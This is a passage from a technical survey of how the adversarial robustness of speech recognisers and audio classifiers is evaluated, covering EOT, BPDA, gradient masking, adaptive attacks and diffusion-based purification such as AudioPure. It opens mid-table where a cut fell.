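| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The last column is the percentage of steps that go the right way minus the percentage that go the wrong way. With one draw the difference is only 8%, but 8% of an adversarial effect can be large. In the earlier example of a ten-second recording, an attacker with 54% of the signs right would raise the loss by about 13$g$ out of a possible 160$g$, which is about 30 times the typical effect of random noise. Randomness on this scale slows an attack greatly but doesn't stop it.

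Taking more steps also averages out noise. If the gradient stays the same and the perturbation never reaches the edge of the budget, 100 steps with one draw each move an audio sample in the right direction overall about 75% of the time. One step with 100 draws does so 84% of the time, using the same number of gradients. Qin and colleagues relied on averaging across steps when they drew a single room at each step of their optimisation. Comparing 100 steps of plain PGD with 100 steps of ten-draw EOT therefore doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of ten times as much computation.

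### When a model without randomness scores lower under EOT

An adversarially trained recogniser is normally deterministic after training, so repeated runs on the same audio produce the same gradient, apart from rounding errors. Averaging these gradients gives the one PGD already uses, so EOT over the model's own randomness should lengthen the attack without changing its result.

Averaging over something else, such as small shifts of the audio, can't create new weaknesses either. Whatever noise $\delta_{\text{EOT}}$ the attack finds within the budget,

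$$L(x+\delta_{\text{EOT}}) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

and the right-hand side is what PGD was supposed to find. If the EOT noise does raise the loss further on the plain, untransformed input, the PGD run was too weak and the original robustness figure was too high. The interesting question is why PGD fell short, and there are several possible reasons.

The model may contain randomness that nobody meant to test. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, may still be active. Some audio front ends add dither, a very faint random noise, before they compute a spectrogram, and others crop or pad recordings at random. One check is to run the same file twice and compare the losses and gradients. If they differ, researchers can turn off each source of randomness in turn and repeat both attacks. The gap between PGD and EOT should close when the responsible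 source is off. If the real product uses dither, the test should include it and the EOT score stands, but if dropout was left on by mistake, the researchers tested a different model from the one people will use.

A rough loss surface can produce the same drop without randomness. One can test for this by comparing two attacks that compute the same number of gradients, one using them on slightly shifted copies of the audio at each step and the other on additional ordinary steps. If the attack with shifted copies is clearly stronger, roughness is a likely cause. One can also examine the surface directly. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of their plateau-ridden classifier along a random direction and saw it jump when the input had changed by less than 0.1%. For audio, one could count how many gradient signs flip after a change much smaller than $\epsilon$.

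A lower score under EOT may be due entirely to more computation. Averaging ten identical gradients is no better than using one, but researchers who switch to EOT often also change the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts. In another of Tramèr and colleagues' cases, changing these settings greatly reduced accuracy without EOT. A group of image classifiers, trained to make different mistakes from one another, had a reported accuracy of 48% under ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%. Fifty steps brought it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which further steps made no difference. Three runs from different random starts took it to 7%. The control for an EOT attack with 100 steps and ten draws is therefore plain PGD with 1,000 gradients, used either for 1,000 steps or for ten restarts of 100 steps.

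Finally, the EOT test may have allowed changes to the audio that the model's training never covered. If researchers optimise over echoes and then score the recogniser on the echoing audio, the echo itself alters many samples by far more than $\epsilon$, and some of the errors may have nothing to do with the attack. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the simulated rooms alone raised the WER on unattacked speech from about 4% to 15%. Researchers can separate these effects by scoring the attacked file without any transformation, after checking that it lies within the budget, and by scoring the clean file with the transformations.

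### Why EOT can weaken an attack

Athalye and colleagues, in the paper that introduced EOT, observed that a wider set of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation. An adversarial image that must survive rotation, shifting and rescaling needs more distortion than one that must survive only rotation. If the perturbation budget stays the same, the attacker ends up with noise that works tolerably under every transformation but isn't ideal for any of them. When the recogniser receives the file directly, optimising for a hundred rooms uses part of the budget on robustness the attack doesn't need, so a lower WER under EOT would be unsurprising.

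Computation limits can have a similar effect. An attacker who is limited to 1,000 gradients and uses ten per step gets only 100 steps. On a smooth, deterministic model, those ten gradients provide nearly the same information, and the attack may stop too soon.

The average loss can also be high even when the attack fails in some rooms. The loss in an untargeted attack has no upper limit, so making a bad transcript worse in one room counts as much as causing the first error in another. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) reports that EOT examples still failed under some transformations, and proposes finding the transformation that most weakens the attack and optimising against it.

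Averaging also cannot repair a badly chosen loss. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a detector that added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted suspiciously. Its designers had already tried PGD with EOT, with little success, because PGD kept producing examples with abnormally high confidence, which the detector could spot. Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss so that the attacked image had to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none once they added EOT.

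### Gradient masking and BPDA

A rough or random loss is one form of gradient masking. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during single-step adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking built into a defence. The gradient may be missing or wrong because a step such as rounding has no useful derivative, it may vary randomly between runs, or it may vanish or explode as it passes back through a very long calculation.

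EOT handles randomness in a defence. For steps without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Rounding every audio sample to the nearest multiple of 0.01 is one such step. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested a form of this rounding among its 22 transformations. Samples of 0.0234 and 0.0235 both become 0.02. Because the output doesn't change, the derivative is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow.

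BPDA runs the real rounding step $g$ on the way forward, so the loss is the true loss of the defended system. On the way back it pretends that rounding did nothing and passes the gradient straight through:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This works because $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so a change that would raise the loss after rounding usually also raises it before rounding, at least over several steps. For other defences, the attacker substitutes any smooth function that behaves like the original. The individual gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps. Using the substitute on the forward pass too is much less effective, since the attack then optimises against the substitute instead of the real defence.

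An attack should combine BPDA and EOT when the defence is both random and non-differentiable, although Chen and colleagues found that BPDA could not break some audio codecs.

BPDA also exposed a problem with adversarial training itself. One image defence replaced each pixel's brightness with a string of ones and zeros, which blocked ordinary gradients. Its designers used an attack designed for these strings in both adversarial training and testing, and reported 80% robust accuracy. Their own results suggested this was too high, because examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attack with less information shouldn't do better. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to lower it to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the strings kept about 50%. Masking the gradients had weakened the attack in both training and testing, so the network never learned to handle the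 harmful inputs.

Purification also proved weaker than reported. PixelDefend cleaned images with a generative model before classification, and its designers thought an attack through the whole system was impractical because the gradients would vanish. They reported 46% accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

Seven of the nine defences in that 2018 study relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the stronger, trained with PGD, kept 47% accuracy on small images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, though it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against other types of perturbation.

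Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- a single-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack without gradients beats one with them;
- an attack with no limit on the noise still sometimes fails;
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger budget doesn't lead to more errors.

Żelasko and colleagues' Transformer made far more errors under FGSM than under PGD, which is the first sign. A model can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating a pass as proof that a model's gradients aren't masked, particularly when the defence injects random noise into the network.

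### Building an attack around the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows everything about the defence, including its weights, its code and the distribution of any random choices, except the values that the defender will draw next time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies this assumption with the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable secret is public.

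By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences and still lowered the reported robustness of every one. Many of the original attacks had worked against an earlier defence, but nobody had properly adapted them to the new one.

The attack should run through the whole system, including any preprocessing and voting. One defence blended each image with several others and averaged the classifier's outputs. Its designers tested it with an attack they called adaptive, which computed several ordinary PGD perturbations and averaged the finished results. Under that attack, the defence appeared to raise an adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy from 42.5% to about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the gradient calculation and averaged at every step, which cut accuracy to 43.9%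 and showed that almost all of the gain had come from the weakness of the original test.

They also broke a speech recognition defence that transcribed part of a recording, usually the first half, and compared the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Adversarial noise often depends on the whole utterance, so a mismatch suggested an attack. The hardest version to break cut the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through.

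An attacker doesn't necessarily have to sample many of a defence's random choices, even when the number of possible choices is huge. Tramèr and colleagues added a term to the loss that made the partial transcript match the beginning of the target sentence at cuts of 25%, 50% and 75%. This also worked for the cuts in between, and the attack fooled the recogniser and the detector every time. The median cap on the noise rose only from 41 to 46 units of 16-bit audio, or from about 0.00125 to 0.0014 on the scale from −1 to 1.

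An attack also has to run until it stops improving. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the result stays the same. With a random defence, the number of draws should be checked separately. A small grid, say 100 and 1,000 steps with one and ten draws each, shows whether the score is still falling as steps or draws increase. It also allows a fair comparison between adding steps and adding draws, because 1,000 steps with one draw use as many gradients as 100 steps with ten.

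Matching computation in this way helps explain a drop in the score, but it shouldn't limit the attack used to report how robust a model is. The main robustness figure should come from the strongest attack anyone managed to run. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing power because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the model more robust.

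Transfer attacks are a useful check because they don't need the target's gradients. They should do less damage than a white-box attack, and if they do more, the white-box attack needs improving. Their strength depends heavily on the source model. In Olivier and Raj's 2022 comparison of speech recognisers, an LSTM encoder-decoder (an older, recurrent design) had a WER of 121% under PGD noise at 25 dB from a CTC model with the same encoder, but only 14% when the noise came from a Transformer CTC model. A test that used only the Transformer as a source would have found almost nothing wrong. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying both the undefended version of the model and another adversarially trained model as sources.

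They also warn against testing an adversarially trained model only with the attack used in training, since the model may have learned to resist that particular attack. Adding close variants of PGD doesn't help much. It is better to use attacks that search differently and take the worst result for each recording across all of them. If one attack ruins half the recordings and another ruins the other half, averaging each attack separately makes the model look safe on half the recordings, even though none is safe from both attacks.

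An attack on a random defence can appear to succeed by luck. If a recogniser makes a particular mistake by chance in 5% of runs, at least one of 20 attempts will show it 64% of the time, even if the attack does nothing. The attacker should therefore choose the adversarial noise first and then score it on new random draws of the defence. Athalye and colleagues guarded against luck by counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

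### The same attacks on different recognisers

Even a carefully run attack can give a misleading ranking if the models have different architectures. Olivier and Raj ran PGD with 100 steps and Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack with 5,000 steps on recognisers trained on LibriSpeech. The targeted attack shrinks its noise after each success, so a high SNR means the model was easy to attack. Olivier and Raj also tried a gradient-free genetic attack, which makes random changes to the audio and keeps the most harmful ones.

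| Recogniser | Clean WER | Targeted attack: success | Targeted attack: SNR | Genetic attack: WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

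The Transformers were more robust than the LSTMs under PGD but less robust under the targeted attack. To fool the LSTM encoder-decoder, the targeted attack needed noise 23 dB louder than it did for the Transformer one, about 14 times the amplitude, and it still failed on a third of the recordings. Olivier and Raj could not explain the reversal. The two attacks differ in their goals and number of steps, so the result doesn't establish that the Transformers' gradients are masked, but it does show that neither attack alone is enough to determine which design is more robust.

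The genetic attack did little damage to any of the models, even with noise at an average of 20 dB. Researchers often run a gradient-free attack to check for masking, and for image classifiers a failed attack is mildly reassuring. The genetic attack's failure against an adversarially trained recogniser would be poor evidence of robustness, because it also did little damage to the Transformers, on which the targeted attack succeeded every time with much quieter noise.

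## Spoken digits: one adversarially trained model under longer, different and EOT attacks

In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked a single adversarially trained speech model using PGD of different lengths, a second kind of noise limit, EOT, and a method that needs no gradients. Because the model stays the same, any change in its score must come from the attack.

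The model classifies a clip of about one second as one of the ten digits from "zero" to "nine", so it is not a full speech recogniser. The clips come from Speech Commands, a public collection of single spoken words, and the model's input is each clip's spectrogram. For adversarial training, Wu and colleagues followed Chen and colleagues in attacking half of the training data with ten steps of PGD, under a cap $\epsilon$ of 0.002 on the change to each audio sample. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, that cap guarantees an SNR of at least about 28 dB.

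They compared this model with AudioPure, their own purification defence, which cleans each clip with a generative model before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. In the L2 columns, the limit is on the total energy of the noise instead of on each sample.

| PGD steps | Adversarially trained, cap per sample | Adversarially trained, L2 limit | AudioPure, cap per sample | AudioPure, L2 limit |
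|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 73 | 89 | 89 |
| 20 | 79 | 70 | 89 | 86 |
| 30 | 78 | 68 | 89 | 83 |
| 50 | 74 | 65 | 85 | 85 |
| 100 | 71 | 65 | 84 | 84 |

On clean clips, the adversarially trained model and the undefended classifier both got 100% of the digits right, and AudioPure got 97%. Ten steps of PGD cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 3%.

### Separating the steps from the norm

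Among the PGD attacks, the adversarially trained model did best against the one it had trained on, which used ten steps and the same cap on the noise. It did 15 points worse when that attack ran for 100 steps. The model and the cap were unchanged, so the ten-step attack had missed harmful noise within the cap.

The L2 norm of the noise is the square root of the sum of its squared samples, and the limit in these tests was 0.253. That number isn't arbitrary. A one-second clip at the common rate has 16,000 samples, and if every one of them changes by the full 0.002, the L2 norm is

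$$0.002 \times \sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 0.253$$

The L2 limit therefore allows any noise that the cap allows, but the reverse isn't true. An L2 attacker can leave three quarters of the clip unchanged and alter the 4,000 samples where the digit is loudest by 0.004 each, twice as much as in training. A perfect L2 attack must do at least as much damage as a perfect capped one.

Switching from capped to L2 PGD lowered the model's accuracy from 86% to 73% at ten steps and from 71% to 65% at 100 steps. Lengthening the attack and changing the norm together lowered it by 21 points, but how much each contributed depends on the order. The extra steps account for 15 points if they are added first and 8 if the norm is changed first, and the norm accounts for the rest. Ten L2 steps did nearly as much harm as 100 capped steps. One possible reason is that capped PGD moves every sample by the same amount,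 while L2 PGD moves the samples with large gradients furthest and so may find the sensitive parts of the clip sooner.

The L2 score had stopped falling by 50 steps, while the capped score lost another 3 points between 50 and 100. Wu and colleagues ran attacks of up to 150 steps and judged that the results level off from about 70, which seems fair for that attack. The step size also matters. Chen and colleagues used the same cap and training recipe on a speaker classifier, which scored 53.8% under 100 steps of size $\epsilon/5$. With the same number of gradients but steps of $\epsilon/40$, its accuracy settled at 47.0%. The lower figure comes from a sample of 1,000 of the 2,887 test recordings, so the two aren't perfectly comparable. The digit model's 71% could well fall by a few more points with a different step size.

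FAKEBOB, the attack without gradients, left the adversarially trained model with 92% accuracy. It sends the model many slightly altered copies of a clip and estimates from the scores which changes help the attack. With 200 rounds of 200 copies, it makes about 40,000 queries per clip. It is a weaker attack than PGD, because it left 21% of clips correctly labelled on the undefended classifier, where PGD left 1%. The 92% measures robustness to an attacker who can only query the model. The result gives no sign of gradient masking, since PGD did more harm.

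### The same model under EOT

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of EOT draws per step and plotted the robust accuracy of the undefended classifier, the adversarially trained one and AudioPure. They give no numbers for these curves in the main text or appendices. They comment only on AudioPure, whose robustness they say barely changes with more draws.

For the adversarially trained model, the curve should be flat if the classifier has no randomness. But the effect of a longer attack could easily be mistaken for an effect of averaging. A researcher who tested this model with ten steps of PGD, then with 100 steps of EOT, and credited the difference to averaging would have reported a 15-point effect of EOT that plain PGD produces by itself.

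Chen and colleagues come closest to providing a tabulated comparison. They adversarially trained several versions of their speaker classifier. One was deterministic, one added random noise to its input, and one randomly compressed the speech features. They attacked the deterministic version with plain PGD and the random versions with EOT.

| Adversarially trained model | Attack | Gradients per recording | Robust accuracy |
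|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, deterministic (Wu and colleagues) | 100 steps | 100 | 71% |
| Speakers, deterministic (Chen and colleagues) | 100 steps | 100 | 47.0% |
| Speakers, random noise (Chen and colleagues) | 100 steps × 50 draws | 5,000 | 59.2% |
| Speakers, random compression (Chen and colleagues) | 100 steps × 275 draws | 27,500 | 60.6% |

The plain and EOT attacks in this table target different networks, so the difference between their rows doesn't measure the effect of EOT. Chen and colleagues also attacked the random-compression model with a single draw per step, which amounts to plain PGD, but they show the result only as the left end of a graph. Accuracy fell as the number of draws increased and levelled off at about 275 draws.

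They also varied the number of steps at one, 100 and 300 draws, and found almost no change beyond 100 steps. This suggests that extra steps can't replace averaging on that model. But the longest single-draw run used only 200 gradients, compared with 27,500 for the strongest EOT attack. A fair test would give plain PGD thousands of steps or hundreds of restarts. No published experiment appears to have run this test on an adversarially trained speech model, so the effect of EOT can't yet be separated from that of extra computation for these models.

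### How AudioPure cleans a clip

AudioPure uses a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise into data by removing the noise a little at a time. Wu and colleagues put DiffWave, an existing diffusion model for audio waveforms, in front of the classifier without retraining either one.

The first stage adds random noise to the incoming clip. After $n$ noising steps, the clip $x$ has become

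$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\, z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\beta_i)$$

where the small constants $\beta_i$ set how much noise each step adds. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, give DiffWave's schedule: 200 steps, with $\beta$ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. AudioPure normally uses only the first three. Their $\beta$ values are about 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.0006}$, or 0.024. That is twelve times the attacker's cap of 0.002, and for speech with an RMS level of 0.05 it is only about 6 dB quieter than the speech itself.

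The second stage removes the noise again in three steps. At each one, the network estimates the noise in the clip, subtracts part of it, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The hope is that the attacker's noise disappears under the random noise and that the network, which learned from ordinary speech, restores only the speech. Wu and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked clips grow more alike as noise is added. The differences between the digits fade as well, so the number of steps is a compromise. These are the robust accuracies under ten steps of PGD:

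| Attacker's cap $\epsilon$ | No purification | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

At the cap used in the main tests, one purification step did 5 points better than three. The default is three steps, to cope with louder attacks.

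Against a 100-step PGD attack, AudioPure scored 84%, which was 13 points above the adversarially trained model with the capped noise and 19 points above it with the L2 limit. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that purification doesn't need to know the attack in advance. That explanation fits the L2 results, since the purifier scored the same under both limits. Against FAKEBOB, adversarial training did better, scoring 92% to AudioPure's 86%.

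The FAKEBOB result also suggests that the white-box gradients on AudioPure weren't very useful. FAKEBOB, which uses only the model's scores, did slightly more harm than PGD with 10, 20 or 30 steps, all of which left 89%. PGD overtook it only at 50 steps, and then by one point. The differences are small, and FAKEBOB used far more computation. But a random defence should hinder FAKEBOB badly, because it can't separate the effect of its own changes on the score from the effect of the defence's noise, so PGD with useful gradients should have done much more harm.

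### The adjoint method and what went wrong with it on images

An adaptive attack on AudioPure requires the gradient through the denoising steps. Backpropagation computes it directly, by storing every intermediate result on the forward pass and then working back through them. Image purifiers often run dozens of denoising steps through a very large network, and storing everything can exceed a graphics card's memory. Wu and colleagues followed DiffPure, the image defence that inspired theirs, and used the adjoint method. It treats denoising as a continuous process and gets the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction, rebuilding the intermediate states as it goes. This uses little memory, but the accuracy of the gradient is limited by that of the numerical solver.

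Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested how much this matters for images. They replaced DiffPure's long denoising run with a shorter one that removes the same total amount of noise, and backpropagated through that. The attack used the shortened run only to compute gradients. Their PGD took 200 steps with 20 EOT draws each, or 4,000 gradients per image. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, depended enormously on the attack:

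| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, gradients from the shortened run | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, gradients from the shortened run | 46.8% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that DiffPure's reported robust accuracy of 70.64% was measured using adjoint gradients with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. The two PGD rows differ only in the source of the gradient, which accounts for the 27.5-point gap between them. For SODEF, another image defence, the adjoint method gave 57.8%, an apparent improvement on the 53.7% of the classifier alone. Direct backpropagation lowered SODEF's result to 49.3%, below that of the undefended classifier.

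This bears on AudioPure's flat EOT curve. An estimated gradient can be wrong in two ways: it can vary from draw to draw, and it can be off in the same direction every time. Write $g$ for the true average gradient, $b$ for the consistent error and $\xi_i$ for the random error in draw $i$:

$$\hat g = g + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i$$

More draws shrink the last term but don't change $b$. If the adjoint method adds a large error to $b$, accuracy will stop falling after a few draws even though the attack is poor. Lee and Kim's adjoint attack also used EOT, and it still overstated DiffPure's accuracy. So the flat curve can't show that the attack on AudioPure was strong.

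Later work also found faults in the corrected attack. *ADBM* (2024) calls the adjoint attack on DiffPure flawed and says the shortened run doesn't give the full gradient either. Gradient checkpointing is more exact and saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, but it takes longer. This slowness is an obstacle with images. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a purifier with nine diffusion steps processed only 16 images a day on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. An attack that needed less computation, using gradients from a U-Net, did no more harm than random noise.

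Changing the type of noise can do even more damage. *TARO* (2026) includes a test with DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues designed for diffusion purifiers. DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes that look natural, so a denoiser tends to leave them in place. Under this attack, a version of DiffPure fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak isn't bound by the usual per-pixel limit, so this result doesn't correct the 46.8% figure. It does weaken the claim that purification works against any kind of attack, which was its main advertised advantage over adversarial training.

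### Does the same problem affect AudioPure?

There are two reasons to expect a smaller error with AudioPure than with DiffPure. AudioPure runs only three denoising steps, which leaves less room for errors to build up, and Wu and colleagues changed DiffPure's equations to match the schedule DiffWave was trained with, partly to get more accurate gradients. On the other hand, three coarse solver steps only crudely approximate a continuous process. DiffWave has about 7 million parameters, so an ordinary graphics card should have ample memory to backpropagate through it three times. The direct attack that Lee and Kim recommend was therefore probably feasible all along.

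Nobody seems to have repeated the digit experiment with direct gradients, but Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-tested AudioPure on another task in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*. They put it in front of a system that decides whether two recordings come from the same person. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers, so lower is better for the defender. The attack was a 50-step variant of PGD with momentum, with the perturbation capped at 30 units of 16-bit audio, or about 0.0009.

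| Defence | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |

Under the attack that ignores the defence, AudioPure looks almost perfect, but so does plain random noise. Bai and colleagues also ran AudioPure without its denoising stage and got 4.05%. At one step, AudioPure adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$, so without denoising it is nearly the same defence as plain random noise, and the compute-heavy diffusion model contributed almost nothing.

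The adaptive attack, which uses gradients through the whole system, multiplied AudioPure's error rate by 2.7 and that of plain noise by 11. The denoiser may remove part of what an adaptive attacker adds, or the gradient may become less useful when it has to pass through the denoiser, so that the attack gets stuck. One could test this by running the recordings computed against plain noise through AudioPure. If they pushed its error rate above 10.40%, the adaptive attack on AudioPure was too weak. The published adaptive results don't include this comparison.

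Bai and colleagues don't mention averaging over several random draws per step. Their attack still does some averaging, because its momentum setting keeps every earlier gradient at full weight, and each gradient came from a different draw. But 50 draws in total is far fewer than the 275 per step that Chen and colleagues needed for a randomized speaker model.

Diffusion purifiers also protect detectors of synthetic speech, but the testing here is weaker. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) purify a clip lightly, then purify it strongly only if the detector's score has changed a lot. They score a defence by adding its equal error rates on clean and attacked clips. Against three attacks not adapted to the defence, the total averaged 5.6% on one detector and 5.2% on another. An adaptive attack raised it to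 25.0% and 14.2%. On the first detector, rounding the audio samples did better, at 20.0%.

That adaptive attack used 20 steps of eight draws each, or 160 gradients per clip, with BPDA for the whole defence. Kayhan and Yan chose BPDA because full gradients through the diffusion model take a lot of computation. BPDA was the weakest attack in Lee and Kim's comparison, 35 points behind the best, so the true error rates under attack are probably higher than the reported ones.

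For the digits, 84% is therefore an upper bound on AudioPure's accuracy under attack, and the real figure is probably lower, though it is hard to guess by how much. An error half as large as the one Lee and Kim found for DiffPure would erase AudioPure's 13-point lead over adversarial training. The adversarially trained model's 71% is more reliable, because ordinary backpropagation through a deterministic classifier gives exact gradients, though a better-tuned attack could still lower it.

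Wu and colleagues report one accuracy figure that no stronger attack can lower. It comes from randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of a clip and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the clip below a certain L2 size can alter it. With 100,000 copies per clip, AudioPure had a guaranteed accuracy of 40% against changes of up to 0.25, practically the same L2 limit as in the attacks. But this version adds so much noise that it gets only 45% right without any attack. A classifier trained on noisy speech, with no diffusion model, had a guaranteed accuracy of 39%.

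### Ten digits and whole sentences

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy when Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned full recognisers, but not here, perhaps because telling ten digits apart is an easy task. A transcript also gives an untargeted attacker many more chances to cause errors than a single digit does.

AudioPure did worse on a slightly different task. On another set of recordings, with four keywords and clips of half a second to two seconds, it got 91% right without an attack and 61% under ten steps of PGD. Wu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the diffusion model on these recordings, and they tested on only 100 of them. There is no result for an adversarially trained model on this set.

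With whole sentences, how well purification works depends on how success is measured. Kühne and colleagues put AudioPure's purifier in front of DeepSpeech and computed targeted noise for 900 sentences. Without purification, DeepSpeech transcribed the longest ones, lasting six to seven seconds, as exactly the attacker's sentence 94% of the time. Two purification steps reduced this to zero, but the character error rate on the attacked sentences fell only from 75% to 60%, and on clean sentences it rose from 14% to 35%.

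The attacker in that experiment computed the noise for DeepSpeech alone, without knowing about the purifier. An adaptive attack could presumably do better, though an untargeted one would hardly need to, because a third of the characters are already wrong before it starts. A digit classifier can tolerate noise only 6 dB below the speech because it needs very little of the sound to tell "three" from "eight", whereas transcription needs much more.

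## A recogniser trained together with its denoiser

Wu and colleagues put an existing denoiser in front of a classifier and retrained neither. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition System using Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) trained a denoiser on adversarial noise, both by itself and as one system with the recogniser behind it. The denoiser trained by itself failed against an attacker who knew about it. Training it as part of the system reduced the damage considerably, even when the recogniser's weights stayed fixed.

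### The recogniser and its defences

Joshi and colleagues defended a hybrid recogniser. Its neural network scores the possible speech sounds in each frame, and a search program combines those scores with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model to find the most likely sentence. The network is a conformer, a Transformer with added convolutional layers for local patterns. The search uses K2, a software library that can also compute gradients.

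In the same research group, Shao, Villalba and colleagues, in *Chunking Defense for Adversarial Attacks on ASR*, attacked a nearly identical recogniser with 12 conformer layers. Its training loss, lattice-free maximum mutual information, compares the correct transcript $y$ with all the competing sequences $w$:

$$L_{\text{MMI}} = -\log \frac{p(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{w} p(x \mid w)\,P(w)}$$

In a targeted attack, the noise therefore has to make the chosen sentence score better than the alternatives, including what the speaker really said.

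Joshi and colleagues compared three defences, the last in two versions:

| Defence | Attacks used in training | Denoiser | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser as pre-processor | Stored in advance | Trained | Unchanged |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Fresh, against the recogniser | None | Updated |
| Joint fine-tuning | Fresh, against the whole system | Updated | Updated |
| Joint fine-tuning, frozen recogniser | Fresh, against the whole system | Updated | Frozen |

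Even when the recogniser is frozen, gradients still pass through it, both to compute the attack on the audio and to update the denoiser. In effect, this is adversarial training applied only to the first layers of the combined network.

### Why stored attacks are not enough

To train a denoiser $D$ on stored attacks, researchers compute noises $\delta_i$ against the recogniser $f$, save them, and typically train $D$ to recover each recording $x_i$ from its noisy version $x_i + \delta_i$. The noises stay the same as $D$ changes. Joint training instead applies the usual adversarial objective to the combined system $f(D(x))$, with new noise computed against the current denoiser at each update.

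An attacker who knows about the denoiser uses the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x))\big) = J_D(x)^\top \, \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\big|_{z = D(x)}$$

The matrix $J_D$ describes how each sample of the denoiser's output depends on each sample of its input. It can't be close to zero everywhere, because the denoiser has to let speech through. Training on stored attacks makes the denoiser respond less to the stored noises, but does little to reduce its response to other noises. A neural denoiser is also differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through it without BPDA.

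Suppose one pattern of noise raises the recogniser's loss by 10 and another raises it by 6, and the budget allows only one. All the stored attacks use the first pattern, so the denoiser learns to remove nine tenths of it and lets the second through. Replaying a stored attack now raises the loss by only 1, but this overstates the defence, because an attacker who differentiates through the denoiser finds the second pattern, which still raises the loss by 6. If fresh attacks are computed against the current denoiser during training, they switch to the second pattern, and the denoiser has to learn to remove that too. Real recordings allow a vast number of patterns, so training may never block them all.

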